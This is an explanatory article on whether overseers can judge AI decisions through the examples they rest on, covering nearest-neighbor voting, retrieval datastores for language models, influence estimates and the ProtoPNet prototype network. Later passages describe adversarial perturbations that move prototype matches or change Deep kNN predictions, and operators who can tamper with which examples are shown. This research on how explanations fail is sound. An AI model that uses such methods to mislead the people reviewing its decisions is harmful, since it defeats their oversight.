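# Can AI decisions be overseen through the examples they rest on? Nearest neighbors, prototypes, influence functions and retrieval

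## What does it mean to ground an AI decision in examples?

An example-based explanation explains an AI system's decision with particular examples, such as past cases, training images or passages of text. Other common explanations list the input features that most influenced the decision, or highlight the part of an image that mattered. Programs that reason from stored cases date from the 1980s, and developers now show examples beside the output of systems as different as skin-cancer classifiers and chatbots that cite web pages. An overseer could use these explanations. An overseer is a person or body that must judge, contest or correct an AI system's decisions, whether a user, auditor, developer or regulator.

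Suppose a dermatologist photographs a dark spot on a patient's back through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifying instrument. Software classifies the spot as malignant and displays five older photographs beside the result, four diagnosed as melanoma and one as a nevus, a harmless mole. The conclusions the doctor can justifiably draw from these photographs depend on how the software reached its result, and a single network can reach it in two ways.

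Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, built both. They started from a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters through repeated small corrections on training examples, which here were photographs labeled with their diagnoses. The trained network represents each photograph internally as a list of 2,048 numbers, called its embedding. The researchers measured how alike two photographs were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which in this system runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two lists point in more similar directions. A rule for comparing examples in this way is called a similarity measure, and somebody has to choose it. A more recent melanoma classifier, in *A Comparative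 Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026), also decides by the five closest stored images but uses straight-line distance. Its developers chose five because it is a common default.

The network's final layer can turn the embedding's 2,048 numbers into a probability for each disease. The software can instead find the stored photographs with the most similar embeddings and count their labels. If four of five neighbors are melanomas, the melanoma probability is 0.8. With 16 neighbors, the two methods distinguished malignant from benign lesions about equally well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, counting neighbors' labels scored 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 on three image collections, and the final layer scored 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847.

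The vote and the final layer can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers for some patients. If the verdict came from the vote, the five photographs determined it, and different labels on them could have reversed it. If it came from the final layer, the software looked up the same photographs separately and they played no part in that step. The screen would look the same in either case. The stored photographs were also the training set, so each may have helped shape the network's parameters, whichever method produced the verdict.

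### Four claims an example can make

Showing an example next to a decision can amount to any of four claims:

1. **Participation.** The example took part in computing this output.
2. **Comparison.** The example stands for a pattern with which the network compares its inputs.
3. **Influence.** The output would differ if the example had been absent from training.
4. **Resemblance.** The example looks like the input or the output, and nothing more.

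A k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) model supports the claim of participation because it decides by a vote among the k stored examples closest to the input. Anyone with access to the stored examples can check the claim by repeating the search and the count. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the nearest-neighbor idea to Alhazen's *Book of Optics* in the early 11th century, which used it to explain how people recognize objects.

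Prototype networks make decisions by comparison. A prototype is a stored or learned reference point tied to training examples, and the network scores an image by how strongly parts of it match each prototype. In PIP-Net, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes it, a match can only add evidence for a diagnosis. The overseer sees a picture that illustrates a pattern, but a person might not pick out the same pattern from it. The word "prototype" is also used in a weaker sense. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) points out that researchers mostly select prototypes to summarize a dataset, without using the model. Those prototypes don't explain any particular decision.

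Training data attribution methods score each training example's influence on a model's behavior. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the quantity many of them approximate, which is how much the behavior would change if the model were trained without that example. Let θ be the parameters after training on all the examples, and θ₋z the parameters after training on all of them except z. If f is the behavior of interest, such as the melanoma probability for this one lesion, the effect of removing z is f(θ₋z) − f(θ). Computing it exactly takes a new training run for every example, so many methods estimate it from gradients. A gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast some quantity (usually the model's error) would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly.

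An example can influence a model's output without looking relevant to it. This matters most for language models, neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) warn that attribution methods may flag training texts whose content has nothing to do with the output.

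The same paper explains resemblance and the confusion it causes. Two research communities use the word "attribution", one for finding a source that supports an answer and the other for finding the training data that produced it. If a language model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometers, a web page with that figure corroborates the answer even if the page was not in the model's training data. Worledge and colleagues conclude that such a citation does little to explain why the model gave the answer or to help repair the model when the answer is wrong. The citation can still be what a user needs, since users often want to know only whether the answer is true.

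Retrieval means searching a collection for items that resemble a query, and it does not by itself settle which claim applies. Software can retrieve documents after a decision, for display, or beforehand, to place them in the language model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) notes that the search step in retrieval-augmented generation is a nearest-neighbor query on text embeddings. The documents were then available to the computation, though the model may not have used them.

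The examples that current medical systems display reveal little about how the systems reach their decisions. *Melan-Dx*, a January 2026 system for diagnosing pigment-cell tumors from tissue images, shows two reference images alongside one case, with scores of 0.5602 and 0.4398. Its developers suggest that such scores help doctors see how confident the system is in each piece of evidence. But the two scores add up to exactly 1, which suggests that they are shares of a total and would add up to 1 even if neither image closely resembled the patient's tissue. A pathologist also cannot tell from the images alone whether they contributed to the diagnosis or only illustrate it.

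The distinction matters if, for example, the dermatologist notices that one of the five photographs is mislabeled. If the diagnosis was a vote among the photographs' labels, correcting the label changes the count at once and may change the diagnosis. If the photographs influenced the network through training, the correction has no effect until someone retrains it. If the software only retrieved them for display, the correction improves the display but doesn't change the diagnosis. More than one claim can be true of the same example. Worledge and colleagues suggest that when a training text exactly matches an output and also strongly influenced it, this is a sign that the model memorized the text.

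### Case-based reasoning and the case for interpretable models

Explaining by precedent entered AI through case-based reasoning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing what one learned there. They trace its roots in AI to Roger Schank's theory of memory and reminding. They credit Janet Kolodner at Yale with the first such program, CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of former US secretary of state Cyrus Vance. In their leading example, a patient reminds a physician of another patient treated two weeks earlier, and the physician reuses that diagnosis, on the assumption that important symptoms prompted the memory and not, say, the patient's hair color.

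Much of the later trouble with examples comes from that assumption. We can ask a physician why a former patient came to mind, but an embedding gives only a number for how close two cases are. That number would be just as high if the network had matched the cases on a feature as irrelevant as hair color.

Early cases also had more structure than today's. Aamodt and Plaza describe a typical case as having some internal structure, and the system adapts its old solution to the new problem. They classify reasoning from lists of numbers with class labels as instance-based, a method that uses many examples to make up for missing background knowledge. Nearest-neighbor classifiers on embeddings belong in this category. Some older systems came closer to what a person disputing a decision would want. HYPO, a legal program from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, used precedents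 to build and assess arguments for both parties to a case.

Interest revived with an argument about faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against building an opaque model and then a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, an overseer cannot tell which explanations fall in the other 10%.

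A model built to explain another model can reproduce its predictions and still give a false reason for them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. The second model's explanation would be that the person is black, even though the first model does not use race.

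She recommends models that are interpretable by design and denies that they must be less accurate. A three-rule model using age, sex and prior offenses was about as accurate on Florida data as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors. For images she points to prototype networks, whose explanations she calls "the actual computations of the model". She also suggests a mandate that would bar opaque models from certain high-stakes uses where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

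The criticism of stand-in models seems sound, but it applies less well to examples. An influence score is a prediction about retraining, which someone with enough computing power can test, and not the output of a second model that imitates the first. The remedy of using an interpretable model instead also has limits. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features, with some from image classifiers, so for a language model one would still have to show that an equally good interpretable substitute exists. Even when a model does decide by its examples, people can inspect only the last step. In the skin-lesion system, anyone can follow the vote, but the 2,048 numbers used to select the voting examples came from a deep network that nobody designed to be readable.

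Tschandl and colleagues mention that one group of the neural network's internal filters might respond to a brown pigment network and another to a cluster of blue clods, but they acknowledge that they proceed without knowing which filter detects what. Mechanistic interpretability research addresses that question by explaining a neural network through its internal features and computations. When examples show that the network treated two lesions as alike, researchers in this field try to find out why.

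### What an overseer needs, and four tests

An overseer first wants to predict where the system will go wrong. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a meta-analysis from March 2026, pooled studies run under clinical conditions and found that AI caught 80.9% of melanomas and correctly cleared 75.6% of other lesions. Dermatologists caught 78.6% and correctly cleared 75.3%, so both missed about one melanoma in five. Tschandl and colleagues expected similar images to help doctors anticipate the software's errors, since a doctor who sees neighbors that look nothing like the lesion can decide to disregard the software, but they did not test this with doctors.

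Some errors come from shortcuts, features that correlate with a diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) cites two studies by Winkler and colleagues on how melanoma networks perform when the photograph contains a surgeon's ink marks or a scale bar. Rudin describes a chest x-ray network that picked up the word "portable", printed on images from one type of machine. Five neighbors that all have ink on the skin might reveal such a shortcut, but a busy doctor might equally see them as five convincing melanomas.

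The overseer's second aim is to contest decisions. A patient, or an insurer refusing to pay, needs the system's actual grounds for the decision, which the law may not guarantee. Rudin observes that it is unclear whether the European Union's data protection rules require an explanation to be accurate, complete or faithful. The third aim is correction, for which stored examples are attractive. Tschandl and colleagues took networks trained on three diagnoses and tested them on images covering eight. When the networks could retrieve labeled images from the eight-diagnosis collection, average precision roughly doubled without retraining, from 0.184 to 0.368 for one network and from 0.198 to 0.403 for another. Retraining on the new images worked even better.

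These aims yield four tests for any method that offers examples.

An explanation by example is **faithful** if the example has the relation to the output that the display implies. How to check this depends on the relation. Recounting is enough to check a nearest-neighbor vote, but checking influence requires counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again without certain examples to see what changes.

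A faithful example can still fail to help people. Barceló and colleagues object that when each neighbor has hundreds or thousands of features, pointing to the neighbors does not show which features mattered. Only trials with people can settle whether examples improve judgment. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) found that probabilities helped clinicians more than similar images did, and that faulty AI misled even experts.

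**Resistance to tampering.** Whoever runs the system usually holds the data and picks the similarity measure, and in a dispute has an interest in which examples appear. Outsiders who can slip items into the collection may have such an interest too.

**Computation at scale.** The smallest skin-lesion collection held 888 photographs, and retraining a modest network once for each would be tedious but feasible. Deng and colleagues report that many traditional attribution methods become computationally infeasible with billions of parameters and vast training sets. They assess methods by how well they predict counterfactuals, how useful they are in downstream tasks and how much computation they need. These criteria come close to three of the four tests. But the downstream tasks are largely technical, such as selecting training data, so a method can score well on them without evidence that it helps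 a person judge a decision.

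## If a model decides by its nearest neighbors, do the neighbors explain the decision?

If examples can explain any system's decisions, they should explain those of a k-nearest-neighbor model, because it decides by majority vote among labeled examples. The designer represents each example as a list of numbers, then chooses k and a way to measure the distance between lists. For a new input, the software computes the distance to every stored example, keeps the k closest and outputs the label that most of them have. With two possible labels, an odd k prevents a tied vote. Two examples can still be equally far from the input, so the rule also needs a convention for ties in distance. Barceló and colleagues classify an input as positive if at least one admissible choice of the k closest has a positive majority.

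The nearest-neighbor rule is simple but performs well. With unlimited data, a model that copies the label of the single nearest neighbor errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. Chen and Shah recount that Peter Hart, then a student, asked Thomas Cover at Stanford in 1966 whether the rule had any good theoretical properties, and the two published this result a year later.

Even the best classifier makes mistakes, because people with identical records can turn out differently. Suppose a share r of loan applicants with a certain record will default, where r is at most one half. The best guess is "will repay", which is wrong with probability r. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbor has practically the same record, so that applicant also had probability r of defaulting. Copying the neighbor's label is wrong when exactly one of the two defaults, which has probability 2r(1−r).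 Averaging over all records gives an error of at most 2R\*(1−R\*), where R\* is the lowest achievable error. If R\* is 10%, copying the nearest neighbor's label is wrong at most 18% of the time. Cover and Hart's proof required some conditions on the data. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs that don't need them.

This result assumes unlimited data, where the choice of distance hardly matters. Stretching one axis leaves the nearest neighbor arbitrarily close, so the bound still holds. With the limited data that real systems have, the same stretch can reverse a decision.

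### What the neighbor list leaves out

Suppose a lender uses the three nearest past borrowers (k = 3) to predict whether an applicant will default. Each borrower's first coordinate is how much more they pay on debt each month than the applicant, in hundreds of dollars, and the second is how many more years they have been with their current employer. The applicant is therefore at (0, 0). Two borrowers who defaulted are at (1, 0) and (1.2, 0), and two who repaid are at (0, 1.5) and (0, 1.8).

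Now the lender starts to record debt in units of fifty dollars. Nobody's circumstances have changed, but the first number doubles for everyone.

| Unit of debt | Three closest borrowers, with distances | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | defaulter (1.0), defaulter (1.2), repayer (1.5) | 2 to 1 for default |
| $50 | repayer (1.5), repayer (1.8), defaulter (2.0) | 2 to 1 for repayment |

Both lists are faithful, since each contains exactly the borrowers who determined the vote. Two borrowers appear on both. The outcome depended on the scale of the first axis, which neither list shows. Stretching that axis by more than a factor of 1.5 would have reversed the outcome. An applicant who sees the first list can confirm that those borrowers defaulted, but she can't learn from it that $100 of monthly debt counts for as much as a year of employment, which would be her real grounds for complaint.

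Chen and Shah acknowledge that practitioners often choose the features and the distance ad hoc, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. But they also defend neighbors as a way to discover a poor choice, since a developer can take labeled examples that the model got wrong, look at their neighbors and see what the distance is matching on. This helps the applicant much less, because she has only one decision to examine and nobody yet knows whether it was a mistake.

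The applicant could at least ask what the two axes mean. With a learned embedding, that question often has no answer, because training sets the coordinates and their relative scales together, and a coordinate need not match any quantity that people have named. If no coordinate corresponds to debt, an objection such as "debt counts for too much" has nothing to refer to.

Having many coordinates also makes stored examples harder to tell apart by distance. A squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the d terms were independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the sum would have mean dμ and standard deviation σ√d, so its spread relative to its mean would be (σ/μ)/√d. With 2,500 coordinates, that is one-fiftieth of the value for a single coordinate. Most stored examples would then lie at nearly the same distance from the query, and a small change to the distance measure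 could reorder them. Coordinates of real embeddings depend on one another, so the crowding is milder than this formula predicts. Still, a list of the five closest examples doesn't show whether the next fifty were almost as close.

### Neighbors at every layer

A deep network computes a different embedding at each of its layers, and an input's neighbors can change from one layer to the next. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used this to check whether the training data support a prediction. Their method takes a network that somebody has already trained and replaces its final step:

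1. Run every training example through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. For a new input, find the 75 training examples with the most similar outputs at each layer.
3. For each possible label, count how many of these neighbors, over all layers, carry a different label.
4. Make the same count for several hundred held-out examples, using their true labels. A label's score is the share of held-out examples whose count is at least as high as the new input's.
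5. Predict the label with the highest score, and report that score as the prediction's credibility.

For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbors. If 60 of them disagree with the label "7", and only 5% of the held-out digits had 60 or more disagreeing neighbors, the credibility of "7" is 5%, which means the training data offer it unusually weak support.

The method was about as accurate as the plain network, scoring 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs. Its advantage appeared on inputs that belonged to none of the classes the network had learned. When Papernot and McDaniel gave letters to the digit network, the network's own probability for its answer averaged 33%, while credibility averaged 6%. For a network trained on house numbers and shown photographs of animals and objects, the figures were 52% and 15%. Credibility also helped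 them find errors in the test data, such as a handwritten 4 labeled 9.

The main attraction of this warning may be that an overseer can use it without looking at any neighbors. But credibility on ordinary house numbers ranged widely, so any threshold would also flag many legitimate images. Attackers who knew the training set and targeted the first layer could change the prediction for 70% of house-number images, although the altered images tended to look ambiguous to people too. The score also measures only whether the neighbors' labels agree. If most of the melanomas in a training set have ink marks beside them, a harmless mole with ink beside it could get melanoma neighbors at many layers, and so high credibility.

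Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbors to investigate a known mistake. An image classifier had labeled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". They retrieved the ten training images with that label that were closest to the photograph in the last hidden layer. These showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of similar color high in the picture. The researchers suspected that the ball had led to the mistake, so they cropped it out. The prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbors showed white tennis players on grass, dressed in white, with one hand in the air.

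The first ten images could be explained by the ball, skin color, the position of the arms or the white clothing. Cropping the image provided the evidence for the ball, though Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that it does not rule out skin color. The neighbors were useful because they suggested what to crop. They did not affect the prediction here either, since the classifier was an ordinary network and the researchers looked only among images with the label it had already predicted.

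### Explaining the distance itself

One response is to ask which features of the input decided the vote, instead of looking at the neighbors. Barceló and colleagues study two kinds of answer. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the classification, whatever the values of the other features. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that reverses the classification.

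The rejected applicant could act on a counterfactual. At the original scale, half a year more with her employer would put her at (0, 0.5), where the defaulter at (1.2, 0) and the repayer at (0, 1.8) are both at distance 1.3. Any longer and the vote would be in her favor. Barceló and colleagues find a counterfactual for a one-neighbor classifier of handwritten digits. Changing 13 of the 784 pixels in their test image changes its classification from 4 to 9. Those pixels are more informative than a picture of another 4 because they show where the shapes of the two digits differ.

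However, counterfactuals take the similarity measure as given. If the lender counts debt in units of fifty dollars, the applicant needs no additional time. She can learn from the half-year how the lender's measure applies to her, but not whether the measure is reasonable.

The choice of distance also affects whether such explanations can be computed in a reasonable time. For straight-line distance and a fixed k, Barceló and colleagues give an efficient method for finding counterfactuals. Its running time grows exponentially in k, so it is manageable for three neighbors but infeasible in the worst case for a thousand. If the distance is the sum of absolute differences, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is at least that hard under every distance they consider. In practice,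 though, standard solvers handled hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples in under two minutes when k = 1.

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, found a cheaper route. They start from the fact that if k = 2q − 1, the vote depends only on which class has the closer q-th nearest example. For the lender q is 2. The second-closest defaulter is at distance 1.2 and the second-closest repayer at 1.8, so the verdict is default. For a defaulter u and a repayer v, they write the comparison at input x as

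z = (x − m) · w, with m = (u + v)/2 and w = 2(u − v).

This equals the squared distance to the repayer minus the squared distance to the defaulter, here 3.24 − 1.44 = 1.8, and a positive value favors default. Two further steps pick out the pair with the right ranks. The calculation is then a small neural network that makes the same decisions as the original vote, so Bley and colleagues can apply layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that works backward through a network and divides its output among the input features. An explanation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice. To test the explanations, they removed features in order of supposed importance and measured how soon the decision changed. Their method identified decisive features better than common general-purpose techniques.

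By the same arithmetic, a list of the k neighbors always omits one of the two examples that settle the vote. The losing class never has its q-th example on the list, because with q examples there it would have won. For the applicant, the missing example is the borrower at (0, 1.8), who repaid. The vote changes on any scale that puts the second defaulter farther from the applicant than this borrower, as counting debt in units of fifty dollars does. Systems that show neighbors could easily show the missing example too.

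Feature-based explanations work best when the features mean something, as debt and years of employment do. Applied to a vote among embeddings, they would identify only unnamed coordinates that mattered. Tracing those coordinates back to pixels or words requires explaining the network that produced the embedding, which is the general problem that deciding by neighbors was supposed to avoid.

### Language models with a datastore

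Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, brought neighbor voting to language models. They first ran a trained model over a large collection of text. At every position they stored a pair, consisting of the model's embedding of the preceding text and the token that came next. The resulting datastore had 103 million entries for their main Wikipedia collection. When the model later writes or scores text, it embeds the text so far, finds the stored embeddings closest to it and lets the tokens that followed them vote, with closer neighbors counting for more. If entry i has embedding kᵢ and next token vᵢ, and f(x) is the embedding of the current text, then

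p_kNN(y) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over the neighbors with vᵢ = y.

The software then mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ·p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ)·p_LM(y).

These neighbors enter the probabilities directly, whereas documents placed in a prompt affect the output only through the model's own processing. The usual measure of success is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. With 1,024 neighbors per token and λ = 0.25, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. A model trained on 100 million tokens and given a datastore of about 3 billion tokens reached 13.73, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached only 15.17.

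As with the lender's change of units, the result depended heavily on the similarity measure. Khandelwal and colleagues compared embeddings taken from different points in the model's last layer. Taking them just before a rescaling step instead of just after it raised perplexity on development text from 16.06 to 17.06. Perplexity without any datastore was 17.96, so this one choice removed more than half of the datastore's benefit.

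λ, the weight given to the neighbors, matters most to someone reading them as evidence. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tried values from 0.1 to 0.3 with 1,600 or 2,048 neighbors. If all the neighbors favor one token, the model alone prefers another, and the software always picks the most probable token, the neighbors prevail only when the model's probability for its own choice exceeds its probability for theirs by less than λ/(1 − λ). That is 11 percentage points at λ = 0.1, 25 at 0.2 and 43 at 0.3. When the model's lead is larger, the word would have been the same without the neighbors, although it is still accurate to show them as part of the computation. An overseer can check this exactly and with little extra computation, because the software has both sets of probabilities at every step and can report whether setting λ to zero would have changed the token.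 If a display of neighbors omits this information, people may credit the neighbors with words they did not determine.

The number of neighbors is also a problem. With 2,048 neighbors and λ = 0.2, the average neighbor contributes about 0.0001 to a probability, and a 200-token answer draws on about 410,000 retrieved passages. It helps that the weights are uneven. Khandelwal and colleagues found that as few as eight neighbors were enough to beat the previous best results, though more neighbors kept improving them. A readable list is therefore possible if one accepts a somewhat worse model. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) found that, with a Wikipedia datastore, a single token received at least 95% of the neighbors' weight at 87% of positions. Even then, hundreds of different passages may support that token.

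### Better recall, no better reasoning

Geng and colleagues tested whether lower perplexity makes a model more capable. They used three relatively small language models, with seven to eight billion parameters, and two datastores: a general one of 610 million tokens and one of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Perplexity fell when the datastore suited the text. On Wikipedia articles, the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-7B fell from 10.63 to 9.74 with the general datastore but rose to 11.33 with the mathematics one. Performance often improved a little on tasks that reward pattern matching, such as judging whether a review is positive.

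Reasoning scores mostly fell. With the general datastore, Llama-2-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 14.83% to 12.05%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, it fell only from 22.72% to 22.53%. Many of the losses are that small and a few scores rose, so the evidence that reasoning didn't improve is stronger than the evidence that it was seriously harmed.

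In a further test, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the benchmarks' own questions and answers, which guaranteed that the correct answer was among the neighbors. The score rose from 25.14% to 49.85% on HotpotQA and from 55.80% to 95.60% on a multiple-choice science test, so better retrieval would help a great deal. Yet even with the correct answer among the neighbors, the HotpotQA score reached only about half of the maximum. Other neighbors can outvote the correct one, and the model's own prediction keeps most of the weight. An overseer who finds the correct answer among the neighbors therefore can't conclude that the model used it.

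Neighbors were especially useful for explaining some of the mistakes. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered Tesco on its own but wrongly answered Asda with neighbors. One retrieved passage contained the phrase "Supermarket giant" followed by Asda, and a reader can see that it resembles the question in wording but doesn't answer it. In another case, textbook passages from the mathematics datastore led a model to judge correctly whether a sentence was positive, although they had nothing to do with the sentence. The neighbors exposed a bad reason for a right answer, which an accuracy check would have missed. User studies can test whether people notice such problems when they see the neighbors.

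### Rare words and the price of storage

Evidence matters most for unusual content such as names and technical terms, which a reader can't easily check from memory. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found that for tokens occurring fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbors on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the model alone did. They had rearranged a Wikipedia collection so that the test text contained more rare tokens. The datastore still lowered overall perplexity, from 17.30 to 15.68, because it improved the prediction of common tokens. These results contradict Khandelwal and colleagues, who argued from individual cases that datastores help most with rare patterns. The claim that datastores improve prediction of rare tokens still appears in the survey *Memory for Large Language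 Models* (2026).

For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, a search for 1,024 neighbors found the correct token less than half the time. "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times. Its average probability fell from 0.320 with the model alone to 0.029 with the neighbors, and in a sample passage the three closest neighbors predicted "the", "Perl" and "a". The average probability of "Song", which occurred 67,141 times, rose from 0.421 to 0.525.

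Nishida and colleagues trace part of the problem to geometry, since the embeddings that precede a rare token are scattered among those of other tokens. Another part comes from the software, which saved space by compressing each embedding of 1,600 numbers into 64 bytes and searching the compressed versions. The resulting errors were larger for rare tokens. The neighbors shown may therefore not be the nearest. The list still accurately shows which neighbors the computation used, but a reader who assumes that the datastore held nothing closer could be wrong.

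Neighbors can help a model recognize a sentence pattern that contains rare words while failing to supply the rare word itself. Liu and Kim (August 2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical version of it. On relative clauses with rare words, a datastore raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that Nishida and colleagues had also used, from 0.41 to 0.70. With frequent words, accuracy rose from 0.89 to 0.95, so the gap narrowed but did not close. This is compatible with the result from Nishida and colleagues because the two studies measure different things.

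Liu and Kim also investigated what makes a neighbor helpful, and found that the benefit came mainly from neighbors with the same grammatical structure. Retrieving sentences by meaning alone mostly left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. For rare words, randomly chosen sentences with the right structure did at least as well as the most similar sentences without that structure. A reader who dismissed a neighbor because it was about a different subject could therefore be dismissing the one that helped.

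Compression is hard to give up because uncompressed datastores are enormous. Han and colleagues report that each token position takes 8,196 bytes at an embedding size of 4,096 numbers. Their datastore for about 1/64 of English Wikipedia took up 570 GiB, so all of English Wikipedia would need roughly 36,000 GiB. The search index and cached predictions brought the total for the 1/64 sample to 602 GiB, while a keyword index of the same text needed about 5 GiB. Geng and colleagues used 44 GB for 610 million tokens, or about 72 bytes each, which is the size of one compressed index entry in Han and colleagues' figures.

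Some developers now remove the datastore to avoid the storage and searching it requires. A method called MLP Memory trains an additional network to reproduce the neighbors' votes, then answers without searching for any neighbors. Han and colleagues replace the neighbors during training too. They give the language model passages found with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, and train the additional network to supply what the passages added. This change raised the average score on five question-answering tests from 32.83% to 34.48% and reduced the material kept for training from 602 to 32 GiB. In both designs, stored examples no longer vote on the answer, so a passage shown beside it could at most have influenced the additional network during training.

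## Do prototype networks compare things the way people think they do?

A nearest-neighbor system has to store every example it might consult, while a prototype network needs only a much smaller set of learned reference points. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. The team, which included Rudin, the critic of opaque models, wanted a network whose identifications could be explained as a birdwatcher might explain them: this head looks like the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and this wing looks like its wing. Accepting such an explanation means assuming that the two heads are close in the network for the same reasons that they look alike to a person, and much of the later research tests that assumption.

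### How ProtoPNet scores a bird

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The encoder, an ordinary image network, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The prototype layer holds ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each a list of the same length as a cell's embedding. The software computes the squared distance d² between every prototype and every cell, and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)). The tiny positive number ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
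3. For each prototype, the software keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. The output layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up, which gives one total per species. The highest total wins.

If a bird's head is at a squared distance of 0.1 from one prototype and its wing is at 1.0 from another, the scores are log(1.1/0.1) ≈ 2.40 and log(2.0/1.0) ≈ 0.69, ignoring ε. With weights of 1, the two matches add 3.09 to the species' total. The score rises steeply at short distances, reaching 4.62 at a squared distance of 0.01. In Chen and colleagues' main example, a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scores 6.499 and the wing 4.392, which by the same formula correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. The display shows two convincing pairs of pictures, but a viewer can't tell from them that one squared distance is about eight times the other.

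Training has three stages. The first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. It penalizes wrong answers and rewards the network when each photograph has some cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another species. The output weights stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 for any other species.

At that point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest embedding of a real patch from the training photographs of its species. The screen can then show that patch as the prototype, because the two have the same embedding. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it leaves confident correct predictions unchanged. The third stage readjusts the output weights and pushes the negative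 ones toward zero, so that the network relies less on ruling out other species.

The design loses little accuracy. Across the six encoders Chen and colleagues tried, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same encoder to 2.9 points above it. Anyone with the scores and weights can redo the addition, just as they could recount a nearest-neighbor vote.

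The pictures of the matching regions are less certain than the sum. To make them, the software enlarges the 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the top 5%. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, point out that this assumes each cell still describes the part of the photograph at the same position. They used a more careful method that traces the score back through the encoder and still found signs that ProtoPNet's prototypes respond to wider areas than the highlighted ones. A box around the head may therefore leave out some of what produced the score.

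### Matches that a person would not see

These displays explain a decision only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used a separate experiment to challenge each direction of this assumption.

In the first, they took correctly classified photographs and searched for small changes that would move a match to an absurd place. No color value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference people don't notice. After the change, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received before. They then tried to move at least one of the five strongest matches in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and 93.0% with another. In their published examples, the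 network still named the right species, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. An overseer might reasonably give this experiment less weight when nobody has a motive to alter the input.

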